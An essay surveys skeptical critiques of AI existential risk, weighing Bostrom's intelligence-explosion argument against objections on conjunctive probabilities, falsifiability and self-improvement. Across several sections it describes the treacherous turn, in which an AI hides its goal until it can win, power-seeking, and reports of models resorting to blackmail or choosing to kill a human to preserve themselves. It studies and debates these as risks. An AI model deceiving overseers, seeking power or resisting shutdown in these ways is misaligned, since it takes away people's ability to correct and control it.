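# Skeptical critiques of existential risk from AI by Kruel, Walsh, Dietterich and Horvitz, and Agar

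## What claim were the skeptics answering, and how far did each disagree?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most versions of the worry start from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own abilities, including its ability to make further improvements. If that process ran fast enough, it could produce a machine that people could neither match nor stop. Between about 2012 and 2016, five critics published objections to this argument: the blogger Alexander Kruel, the AI researchers Toby Walsh, Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, and the philosopher Nicholas Agar. Below, "the skeptics" are these five, and "the advocates" are the people who argue that the risk is serious. None of the skeptics claimed to have shown that disaster was impossible,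 and they disagreed with the advocates at different points in the argument.

### From Good to Bostrom

The idea is nearly as old as AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, described it in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He observed that once people had a machine good enough at design, they could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. He named two possible endings, utopia and the extermination of the human race, and thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

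In his better-known statement, from 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Bostrom (2014) includes that condition when he gives the passage in *Superintelligence*, but Walsh (2016) omits it when he quotes the passage in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. According to a Gizmodo article, writers almost always omit both the condition and the paper's opening sentence, in which Good held that human survival depends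 on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good wanted the machine built, and he saw that someone would have to keep it under control.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, turned Good's paragraph into a book. Both Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, and Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, have restated its central argument, which in outline runs like this:

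1. Researchers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can do, or something less rounded with a particular talent for coding and AI research.
2. Since people could design this machine, and it is about as capable as they are, it can improve its own design. Each improvement makes it better at improving itself.
3. In a short time the process yields a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across very many domains.
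4. The superintelligence has the means to bring any resource on Earth under its control, people included.
5. It has a goal that conflicts with human survival.
6. People get no second chance to correct the mistake.

Bostrom does not say that all this will happen. He calls existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion, and he writes that the prospect would deserve the utmost seriousness even if its probability were only moderately small. A critic who shows that the explosion is unlikely has therefore not yet contradicted him. (Agar reads "existential catastrophe" simply as human extinction, which is narrower than the definition given above.)

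Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) argue in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that two things could make the change from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence sudden. These are the self-improvement loop and what they call a computing overhang. If hardware keeps getting cheaper before anyone manages to write the software for general intelligence, there will be plenty of cheap computing power to run that software once it exists. Copies of the AI could soon outnumber people, and each might run thousands or millions of times faster than a human mind. A change that takes minutes, hours or days is called a fast takeoff, and it matters to the argument because it would leave people too little time to respond.

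The conflict of goals rests on two theses. The first, which Bostrom (2012) calls the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A machine could be far more intelligent than any human and want only to calculate more decimals of pi. Muehlhauser and Bostrom add that even among people, the clever are not always decent. The second is the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation, because these help with nearly any final goal. Muehlhauser and Bostrom give the example of a machine whose only goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The machine would have no ill will toward people, but it would still have reason to take the resources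 they live on, and to treat them as a threat because they would not want to give those resources up.

Giving the machine a friendly goal is not enough either, because it may satisfy the goal's wording but defeat its purpose. Agar repeats Bostrom's example of a machine that is given the goal "make us smile" and paralyses people's facial muscles into constant smiles. Bostrom uses the term "control problem" for the general difficulty of ensuring that a superintelligence acts compatibly with human interests.

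Engineers usually handle such difficulties by building something, watching it fail and fixing it. Bostrom thinks this would not work here because of what he calls the treacherous turn: an AI cooperates while it is weak and passes its makers' tests, then acts on its own goal once it is strong. The AI need not have planned this from the beginning. If its goal is to make its sponsor happy, it may give excellent service while that is its only method, then become intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. If by then it has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to get its way against all opposition, nobody can stop it. Otherwise, it can hide its plan until it has that advantage.

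Walsh answers a slightly different claim, which concerns a technological singularity. He defines this as the point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially, quickly exceeding human intelligence by orders of magnitude. He admits that the name is loose. The function 1/(1 − *t*) has a mathematical singularity at *t* = 1, because its slope grows without bound as *t* approaches 1, but an exponential function such as 2<sup>*t*</sup> has a finite slope at every *t*. Whether growth counts as exponential also depends on the scale, since an exponential curve becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Bostrom avoids the word "singularity" because people have used it in too many senses, though Walsh lists him among those who predict one. The two claims also differ in substance. Bostrom's argument needs a very large rise in intelligence within a short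 time, but that rise need not follow an exponential curve.

### The five critics

Kruel was a blogger, not an AI researcher, who wrote under the name XiXiDu on LessWrong, a discussion site that many of the advocates also used. From 2011 to 2013 he published interviews in which he asked various people for their views on AI and its possible risks, which Gyrodiot (2020) later collected in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*. He made his own case in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, a post from about 2012 that he described as informal and hoped to improve. In it he asked whether a person who wants to do as much good as possible should give money to the Singularity Institute (SIAI), the AI-risk charity that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. He thought probably not, because the case for giving depends on a long list of premises all being true. He called some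 of the ideas behind those premises implausible and wrote of others only that nobody knows.

Walsh, of the University of New South Wales and the Australian research organisation Data61, denied much less than his title suggests. He expected AI to reach superhuman intelligence in 30 or 40 years, and said that many of his colleagues did too. He called the runaway improbable and gave six arguments against it, ranging from diminishing returns to the limits of computation. Without a runaway, he thought, people might have to program much of the superhuman intelligence "painfully" themselves, and the effects on the economy and society might be less dramatic than either optimists or pessimists had predicted. He still wanted planning to begin at once for AI's effects on work and war. He did not discuss whether a superhuman AI that people had built slowly could acquire a dangerous goal, so his paper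 does not weaken the orthogonality thesis.

Of these skeptics, Dietterich and Horvitz had the highest standing in the field. Their joint column, *Rise of Concerns About AI*, appeared in October 2015 in *Communications of the ACM*, a journal for computing professionals. Dietterich was then a professor at Oregon State University and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and Horvitz ran Microsoft Research's laboratory in Redmond, according to Linn's *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns*. Horvitz was also a former AAAI president. They wrote that a chain reaction of self-improvement runs counter to what computer scientists understand about the limits of algorithms, but allowed that self-design might still bring "significant jumps in competencies". They also wrote that an autonomous system with little human oversight and access to large weapons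 systems, or to machines that can synthesise biologically active molecules, could do great harm without being particularly intelligent.

Dietterich and Horvitz asked computer scientists to keep investigating every pathway to loss of control, even if they judged the risks to be "very small and far in the future". They made this concession in passing and gave no estimate to support it. They considered five nearer risks more pressing, from software bugs to the economic effects of automation. They also called for deeper study of how superintelligence might lead to even temporary losses of control, and for safety practices to counter the risk if it proved significant. In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, Dietterich (2015) argued that an explosion would not happen by accident but that "we cannot rule out the possibility". He proposed limiting the autonomy and resources that an automated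 design system can pass on to the devices it designs.

Agar, a philosopher at Victoria University of Wellington, accepted more of Bostrom's premises than any of the other skeptics did. He thought it reasonable to expect AGI eventually, and he agreed that nobody had yet solved the control problem. He also granted that if a superintelligence formed the goal of exterminating humanity, people could probably do little about it. But he argued that progress in AI is unlikely to produce a superintelligence with that goal, and that Bostrom's thought experiments support only the claim about what would happen if it did. Agar expected a solution to the control problem to come out of AI research itself, in which case delaying the research would delay the solution. He called an unfriendly superintelligence "possible but very improbable", and held that fear of it should not hold up the benefits of AI.

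| Critic and text | Accepts | Denies or doubts | Recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel, *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* | That nobody knows whether explosive self-improvement is possible | That all the premises behind a fast takeoff are likely to hold together | Regarding SIAI as probably a poor choice of charity |
| Dietterich and Horvitz, *Rise of Concerns About AI* | That self-design could bring large jumps in ability; that autonomous systems can be dangerous without high intelligence | That a chain reaction fits what is known about algorithms; that loss of control is likely or near | Putting near-term risks first, while also studying loss of control |
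| Dietterich, writing alone | That an intelligence explosion is possible | That one could happen by accident | Limits on the autonomy and resources of machine-designed systems |
| Walsh | Superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years | Runaway exponential growth in intelligence | Planning now for effects on work and war |
| Agar | AGI; that the control problem is unsolved; that a hostile superintelligence would probably win | That AI progress is likely to produce a hostile superintelligence | No delay to AI research |

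### How Dietterich and Horvitz came to be read as dismissing the risk

In 2015 some readers and newspapers took the two AAAI presidents to be dismissing the whole matter. This impression began with an article that appeared before the October column. On 26 January 2015 the Computing Community Consortium, which promotes computing research, posted the opening of *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, by Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), on its blog. The column reused much of this article, but not the sentence "AI doomsday scenarios belong more in the realm of science fiction than science fact."

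At about the same time, the BBC published a story under the headline *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief*. Its source was a video marking Horvitz's receipt of an AAAI prize, not the article or the column, which would not appear for another eight months. Horvitz said in the video, of the prospect that people might lose control of certain kinds of intelligence, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." The Irish Times reported in *Microsoft research chief says AI 'will not end human race'* that he had "dismissed fears" for human survival. That is close to what Horvitz expected, but he also expected those who build AI systems to be "very proactive" about how they put them to use, which is different from saying that no precautions are needed.

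A LessWrong post then combined the article with the press coverage, linking to the January article, mentioning the BBC, and describing Dietterich and Horvitz as "downplaying AI existential risks". The excerpt ended at the sentence about science fiction. A commenter, jsteinhardt, objected that the quotation stopped mid-paragraph, just before the article turned to how much work remained on the risks of relying on AI, and asked for the missing text and an accurate title. The poster replied that quoting someone's actual words could not be inaccurate, but restored the text and removed the title. The post is now headed *misleading title removed*. Another commenter pointed out that Dietterich and Horvitz were the second and third names on an open letter about AI safety from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with such risks.

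The correction was deserved, though it did not settle everything in Dietterich and Horvitz's favour. The restored paragraphs, on programming errors, cyberattacks and misunderstood instructions, show that they took AI safety seriously, but not that they took extinction seriously. Dietterich was still contrasting science fiction with fact in March, when Stauth (2015), in *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy*, reported his views for Oregon State University. In the same release, he welcomed Elon Musk's gift of $10 million to the Future of Life Institute as "a very important step". The October column omits the sentence and explicitly asks for research on superintelligence and loss of control, so it is the better guide to what the two were prepared to say together.

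## Does the case for catastrophe rest on a long chain of unproven assumptions?

Kruel had posted *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* by 13 March 2012. Its central argument is about probability. A dangerous intelligence explosion needs several things to be true at once, and the more it needs, the less likely it becomes. He listed five premises:

1. Fast recursive self-improvement is logically possible.
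2. It is physically possible.
3. It is economically feasible.
4. It is the default outcome of creating AGI.
5. People develop AGI quickly, not by slow and controllable steps.

Kruel wrote the probability of the explosion, for which "FOOM" is slang, as

P(FOOM) = P(P1 ∧ P2 ∧ P3 ∧ P4 ∧ P5)

where ∧ means "and". He added that many more premises would have to hold too, and called the case for a fast takeoff "strongly conjunctive". In a conjunctive model, as *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains, a disaster happens only if several conditions hold together, so it cannot be more probable than the least probable of them. In a disjunctive model any one of several conditions is enough, and the disaster is at least as probable as the most probable of them.

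Kruel put no numbers into his formula, and the result depends heavily on which ones are used. If the five premises are independent and each has a probability of 0.5, the answer is 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.03. If instead the first has a probability of 0.5 and each later one has a probability of 0.8 given that the earlier ones are true, the answer is 0.5 × 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.20, more than six times as high for the same number of premises. The second method is valid in general, while the first is valid only when the premises are independent.

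Kruel's premises do bear on each other, as commenters under the post pointed out. Anything that people can afford to build is physically possible, and anything physically possible is logically possible. The third premise therefore implies the first two, and P(P1 ∧ P2 ∧ P3) is simply P(P3). Someone who gave each of the three a probability of 0.5 and multiplied would get 0.125, when the right answer is 0.5. The commenters also denied that the last two premises were necessary. An outcome can happen without being the default, and an explosion could come a thousand years from now. (The fifth premise does matter to the danger, since slow development would give people more time to learn from small mistakes.)

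Kruel replied that he had not meant to count anything twice, and that he was "simply wrong" if the post suggested it. He had wanted to show that the risk from AI is less likely to materialize than to be logically or physically possible. That is true but a much weaker claim. A reader who is already sure that explosive self-improvement is physically possible learns nothing from it about how likely it is to happen.

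One commenter, gwern, showed how easily this method produces a low number. If nobody should ever be more than 99% sure of anything, confidence in a theory with two premises can be at most 0.99<sup>2</sup>, or 98%. Splitting each premise into three smaller ones, each with the same limit, lowers the maximum to 0.99<sup>6</sup>, or 94%, though the theory hasn't changed.

Kruel's interviews contain an example of the same difficulty. He asked Abram Demski, a doctoral student in computer science, how probable human extinction would be if people built a self-modifying AI that nobody could prove safe. Demski took this to mean an AI of roughly human level and named five conditions under which extinction would be quite likely: the AI has long-term goals of its own (0.1), it has not learned to live among people (0.1), it finds spare computing power on the internet (0.9), its goal is very bad for humans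 (0.5), and it has no equally capable peers (0.1). He first gave the product as 0.000045, but a reader noticed that he had multiplied by 0.1 once too often, and the corrected figure is 0.00045. Demski then said that this scenario was fairly narrow and put the total at about 0.001 to allow for others, so more than half of his final estimate came from outside the chain he had multiplied. He also wondered whether the long list of factors reflected the real situation, or whether he had found so many because he was looking for reasons to lower the number.

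### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of SIAI, called this problem the "multiple-stage fallacy". Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quoted his post on it on 17 March 2016. For example, in August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and arrived at an overall chance of 2% or less. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 75%.

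Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on a reference site, accepts that a low estimate of Trump's chances may have been reasonable in August 2015, but places Silver's mistake in the later stages. If Trump got through the first four, he was probably a much stronger candidate than Silver had supposed, so 50% was too low for each remaining stage. People find it hard to change their minds this much about something they are only imagining. The entry adds that people avoid very high and very low probabilities and forget that an outcome may have more than one route, and that a motivated skeptic can always think of another stage.

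Yudkowsky advised against ever reasoning this way. That goes too far, because some events do need many things to go right or wrong, and multiplying their conditional probabilities is then the correct method. The method does not favour the skeptics either, since its best-known example in this field comes from someone arguing for concern.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how likely certain AI systems were to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or strategy. They also make plans, carry them out, and understand what gaining power over people would do for those plans. Carlsmith divided the question into six premises, estimated the probability of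 each assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities to get about 5%. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%.

Nate Soares of MIRI had already called Carlsmith's 5% far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), he put his own numbers on the same premises and got about 69%. In the table, "aligned" describes a system that will not seek power in ways its makers did not intend.

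| Premise, given those above it | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems, and afford to | 65% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
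| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | about 5% | about 69% |

Carlsmith's premises do not include explosive self-improvement. He wrote that he was less concerned than some other authors with very rapid progress, or with a single system that dominates the world. A skeptic could therefore refute FOOM without refuting his argument, although the fourth and fifth premises would become less likely, because slower progress gives people more time to correct their mistakes. Kruel's formula applies to the argument that SIAI was making in 2012, so it has less force against the one that advocates have found since, which does not depend on FOOM.

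Carlsmith warned readers not to rely on his 5%. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also listed several ways an argument with many steps can mislead. He noted that his figure was a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if one premise were false.

Soares did not think these warnings were enough, because he thought the form of the argument had largely produced the answer. If people want to seem reasonably uncertain and give each of *n* steps about 50%, they will end up near 1 in 2<sup>*n*</sup> whatever the subject. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's answer lies between the two. Carlsmith got about 5% again from a version with three premises, but he had tried to keep his numbers consistent between versions, so the agreement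 proves little.

Soares also suggested treating survival as the outcome that requires many steps. Suppose that people will survive until 2070 only if they have at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers are competent and take it seriously. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would put the chance of survival at 22.5%. Soares offered these numbers as an illustration, not as his own estimates. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes the related complaint that Carlsmith framed the problem as one of avoiding a catastrophe, when people need to reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

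Carlsmith, whose replies appear alongside Soares's comments, answered that survival does not strictly require all three conditions. For example, researchers who were not especially competent might still solve an easy problem. He thought that arguments differ in how many separate steps they have, and that finding the right number takes judgement. Three questions seemed separate to him: whether powerful AI arrives by 2070, whether it is hard to align, and whether people fail to cope. He did not see how he could use fewer.

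The exchange does not settle which division is right, but the table shows where most of the disagreement lies. Replacing only Carlsmith's numbers for the third and fifth premises with Soares's raises the total from 5% to 27%. Those two premises concern how hard it is to align an AI and whether people could contain the damage. We cannot answer either question with a rule about multiplying probabilities. Soares may be right that Carlsmith's two figures of 40% show a reluctance to commit himself, but he still needs independent reasons for his own figures of 90% and 95%.

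### More than one route

Catastrophe may also have several routes. If there are three independent ones, each with a probability of 0.03, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.97<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.09. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) divide the ways AI might lead to the death of all or almost all humans into five. States, institutions, individuals or the AI itself might intend the killing, or it might happen without anyone intending it. To survive, people have to prevent all five. Most of these do not require self-improving AI, so they do not make FOOM more probable, but they do mean that a low P(FOOM) does not by itself make catastrophe improbable.

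*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that counting routes to catastrophe can mislead as badly as counting stages. The arithmetic is the reverse of Soares's, since six independent routes at 50% each give a 63 in 64 chance that at least one leads to catastrophe. Routes may also have a common cause, so if AI turns out to be easy to align, several of them become less likely together.

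Kruel discussed the choice in a companion post, *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* A reader replied that the choice was a false one because, logically, a claim made of "ands" can always be rewritten as one made of "ors". Kruel was right that a detailed story about FOOM is less probable than any single part of it. How much less probable depends on the evidence for the parts, and he thought there was hardly any.

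### Speculation and evidence

In his abstract, Kruel described the case for SIAI as mainly "highly specific, conjunctive, non-evidence-backed speculations on possible bad outcomes". He explained in the comments that he had copied the phrase from an email by someone who knew far more about the subject than he did.

The complaint became clearer when Kruel argued with another commenter, Yvain, who put the chance that an unfriendly AI would seriously damage or destroy civilisation within a few centuries at perhaps 50%. If an asteroid had the same chance of hitting the Earth, Yvain wrote, he would be shaking people and asking why they were not doing more about it. Kruel answered that nobody may assign an unfounded conjecture a probability of 50% because there is no evidence either way, and then point to the enormous stakes. He was right, because ignorance does not support one figure over another.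 Assigning 50% to the conclusion out of ignorance makes the risk 50%, but under Kruel's own formula, assigning 50% to each of five independent premises for the same reason makes it about 3%.

Kruel also wanted someone to explain how an AI would take over. According to gwern, people had already proposed dozens of scenarios, but none would ever satisfy the critics because some doubt would remain about each until an AI carried it out. Another commenter objected that his doubt was massive, not slight, and said that he looks for cars before crossing a road but doesn't look up for meteorites.

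Others have since gone further and called the case unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against it. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's reasoning premise by premise. He holds that a claim without testable hypotheses is religious speculation, not science, and that this applies to claims that AI will destroy humanity. He also thinks these claims contradict themselves, because they describe an AI that is capable of destroying the world yet foolish enough to follow a rule blindly. The charge of contradiction fails if the orthogonality thesis is true, since a machine could then be extremely good at pursuing a goal nobody wanted it to have. The charge of untestability, even if correct, shows only that the danger is unproven.

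Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a more careful case. They have an interest in the answer, since they founded Mechanize, an AI company, and they open their essay by saying that their critics expect their work to destroy the world. They criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present training methods give AI systems preferences very unlike human ones, and that sufficiently powerful systems would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett and colleagues want falsifiable predictions about systems weaker than a hostile superintelligence, and they find none in the book.

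Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence from existing models in an online appendix. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, several models in a hypothetical scenario chose to kill a human to preserve themselves, and the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviours are rare, and that they are recognisably human, which is the opposite of what would support the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares think the friendly behaviour that people see every day reveals little about a model's motives, because its makers trained it to behave that way. Barnett and colleagues argue that, by the same reasoning, a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

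The cookie example shows a real error. If blackmail makes hidden motives more probable, then the absence of blackmail must make them less probable, at least slightly. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore cannot count bad behaviour as evidence and give good behaviour no weight. But they can reasonably give it less weight than Barnett and colleagues do, because training comes close to selecting a chatbot from a huge number of candidates for seeming friendly, and nobody selected the colleague in the example that way.

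Two other arguments by Barnett and colleagues are weaker. They call the theory untestable, but they also write that it would most naturally predict that people often catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. If the theory predicts this, it is testable, and the evidence so far counts against it. Their complaint is more convincing as a criticism of how Yudkowsky and Soares respond to awkward results than as a criticism of the theory. They also assume that human-like drives would be reassuring, but one reader of the essay pointed out that a human who became superintelligent could be very dangerous even without alien preferences.

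Another reader defended arguments that do not rest on experiments, because some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and critics dismiss it as artificial when researchers produce it earlier. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands proof of the final disaster. But advocates still need to give evidence for their premises, since whether training gives a model the goals its makers intended is a factual question that studying today's models can help answer.

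Some critics have tried to make the case easier to test. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) looked for gaps in the usual argument and, for many of them, described what the world would look like if the gap mattered. For instance, if AI systems do not naturally pursue goals strongly, companies should be able to build non-agentic systems easily, and training should never unexpectedly produce an agent. If AI values come close enough to human values, a system trained to care about the same things as a particular person should usually do so. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) similarly restates Carlsmith's premises as separate claims about misaligned goals, power-seeking and other matters, so that people can look for evidence on each.

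The case for catastrophe cannot be tested in full, because nobody can run an experiment that ends in human extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends studying the intermediate steps, such as how long an AI can operate reliably by itself, how soon people notice hazardous behaviour, and whether they can stop it. Even then, a final estimate would depend on assumptions about steps that nobody has observed. Published probabilities of doom therefore remain personal judgements, and there is no standard method for making them, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

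### What nobody had observed by November 2025

El Louadi (2025), a University of Tunis researcher, compared the classic argument with what had happened by 30 November 2025 in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. He found no sustained recursive self-improvement, no autonomous "strategic awareness" and no lethal misalignment that resisted correction, all of which the argument requires. He concluded that their absence after sixty years should make people more skeptical of a near-term catastrophe.

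The absence of an explosion so far should make us more skeptical to the extent that the advocates' theory made it unlikely. Good and Bostrom expected an explosion only after someone had built a machine about as capable as its designers, so on their view there would have been none in the first decades of AI research anyway. The absence of an explosion is much stronger evidence against a forecast that gives a date, and El Louadi was also writing about one such forecast, the scenario *AI 2027*.

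Two of El Louadi's charts support his argument less than he claims. The first shows smooth progress from 2012 to 2025, without the sudden acceleration that an intelligence explosion would bring, but it plots predicted rather than measured performance. He calculated the predictions from the growth in computing power, using a formula that assumes a smooth relationship, so the chart could not have shown a sudden acceleration from any cause other than computing power. The second compares annual research spending, which rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so the gains have to shrink as models approach the top, whether or not research is becoming less productive.

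A year later, El Louadi's statement about self-improvement still held if read strictly, because no AI was known to have kept improving itself, cycle after cycle, without people directing the work. But in August 2026 Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* described AI as increasingly useful in AI research and considered the conditions under which this might lead to an intelligence explosion. The feedback that Good described had therefore partly begun, with people still involved. El Louadi had also written that no leading model had ever proposed, tested or introduced a fundamentally new architecture of its own. Outsiders can hardly check whether this is still true, because the leading companies no longer publish full details of their models' design.

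Two other statements were doubtful even when he made them. He called current models "narrow", although Barnett and colleagues had observed in the same week that millions of people used them in situations very different from their training data. Whether he was right about strategic awareness depends on what the phrase means. If it means a settled plan to gain power in the real world, nobody had shown that models had one. Carlsmith, however, uses it to mean only that a system understands what gaining and keeping power would do for its plans. Models that chose to kill a human to preserve themselves, even in an invented scenario, had shown at least some of that understanding.

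The statement about lethal misalignment also still held, in the sense that no AI had slipped permanently out of human control and caused a catastrophe. El Louadi added that the rate of catastrophic failures had fallen "by orders of magnitude year after year", but he gave no figure or reference. The charge of unfalsifiability is strongest here. If an AI with bad goals would behave well until it was sure of winning, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, then good behaviour from a capable model doesn't show whether its goals are good or bad. To find out, researchers would need a way to identify a model's goals without relying on how it behaves when it knows people are watching.

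## Can an AI that is good at tasks also improve its own ability to learn?

Recursive self-improvement requires a machine that can make itself or its successor better at learning. El Louadi could not find any such self-improvement in 2025. Three of Walsh's six arguments are reasons to doubt that a machine could do this. It may think faster without thinking better, nothing special has to happen when it reaches the human level, and being good at a task is different from being good at learning. Walsh counted the last among his strongest arguments, and it is the one that the events of 2026 test most directly.

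### Speed and intelligence

People who expect a singularity often point out that silicon is much faster than the brain, and that under Moore's law its advantage doubles roughly every two years. Walsh replies, adapting an idea from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. He accepts that faster computers have helped AI, because they let programs learn more quickly and from more data. But human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, and he doubts that a higher clock speed can replace them.

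Kruel made the same point about four years earlier. In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* he asks whether a chimpanzee's brain, run a million times faster, would quickly reach human-level intelligence. If it would not, he sees no reason why a human-level mind should quickly surpass the human level if sped up. He also imagines a Babylonian mathematician uploaded into a supercomputer. Even with a detailed explanation of how his mind worked, the mathematician would not know where to look for modern science, because the ideas he lacked would not be "signposted".

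The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2017) replies to each of Walsh's arguments in *The Singularity May Be Near*. He objects that nobody has done the experiment with the dog. Animals have learned some sign language and basic arithmetic, so he argues that a dog with thousands of years of lessons might learn to play decent chess. He answers the objection that dogs lack the necessary brain structures by noting that some people who are missing most of their brain have nearly normal abilities. This is weak evidence about dogs, since the brain tissue these people still have is human. His comparison with computers is better. An Intel 286 processor is too slow to recognise live speech, but could do it if it ran fast enough.

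The dog and the processor give opposite results because speed helps only where some ability already exists. Suppose a system has a probability *p* of solving a problem at each attempt, the attempts are independent, and someone can recognise a correct answer. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 0.1, ten attempts bring the chance to 65% and fifty bring it above 99%. If *p* is zero, as Walsh presumably thinks it is for the dog, the chance stays zero for any *n*. Real attempts are seldom independent, because a system often fails repeatedly for the same reason, so the gain is usually smaller than the formula gives.

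Some of Walsh's own evidence shows that computing power can do more than his dog example suggests. He quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who said that earlier neural networks had not broken records for recognising continuous speech because "they were not big enough". More computing power made larger networks practical, and these could do things that the smaller ones could not. Walsh is still right about clock speed alone, and Yampolskiy agrees with him on this point. In earlier work that he quotes alongside Walsh's, Yampolskiy wrote that a system with more memory or a faster processor performs better but does not become better at improving itself. He wrote that it would have to invent a faster kind of memory or a new algorithm to do that.

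### Experiments and a society of minds

Kruel had another reason to doubt that a sped-up mind would discover much. He thought important discoveries come from exploring many routes at once, including some that look useless beforehand. When Benoît Mandelbrot began to study fractals, for example, nobody could foresee that film-makers would use them to generate landscapes. Kruel thought this kind of search needs random variation, much experiment, and "a whole society of minds" that want different things. An AI with one simple goal might solve well-defined problems but would lack the variety of interests that leads people to new ideas. A sped-up Babylonian civilisation would reach some insights sooner, but Kruel asked how many of them would depend on experiments that could not go much faster.

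This is a plausible account of discovery, but it does not show that software cannot work in the same way. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer code, has several of the features on Kruel's list. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a programmer gives it instructions, starting code, and an evaluator program. Language models then propose changes to the code, and the evaluator scores each new version. The system stores the best of the correct versions in a database and uses them as starting points for further changes. To preserve variety, it can evolve separate populations of programs on "islands".

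AlphaEvolve therefore gets variation and feedback without a society of people, but a person still has to specify in advance what counts as an improvement. Kruel's doubt still applies to discoveries that nobody could have specified. His point about experiments is weaker for AI research than for physics or medicine because most AI experiments are computer runs, though these still take time and hardware. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's researchers use AI, lists computing power as one of the limits on progress.

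### The human level as a tipping point

Walsh next disputes Bostrom's 2002 claim that human-level AI "leads quickly" to AI above the human level. He asks which human Bostrom has in mind. Intelligence ranges from the cockroach through the mouse to the human, and people also differ in intelligence, so the critical level might be that of an average person or of the cleverest person who ever lived. Walsh expects that we will learn from AI that human intelligence is not special, much as we learned from Copernicus that the Earth is not the centre of the universe and from Darwin that people differ little from apes. He allows that there may be a tipping point, but sees no reason why it should be at the human level.

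Advocates argue that humans are the only animals able to design intelligent machines, so a machine that equalled them could do so too. Walsh replies that this assumes what it is supposed to prove, because people may not be clever enough to build a machine that could start a singularity. This reply fits badly with his own forecast that superhuman AI was 30 or 40 years away. If people can build such a machine, then a machine with every human ability can at least repeat their work. It might need many copies of itself, since a whole research field would have built it. That suggests an answer to Walsh's question about which human a machine would have to equal. But it does not show that the machines would go much further than their makers, and Walsh is right to ask for an argument that they would.

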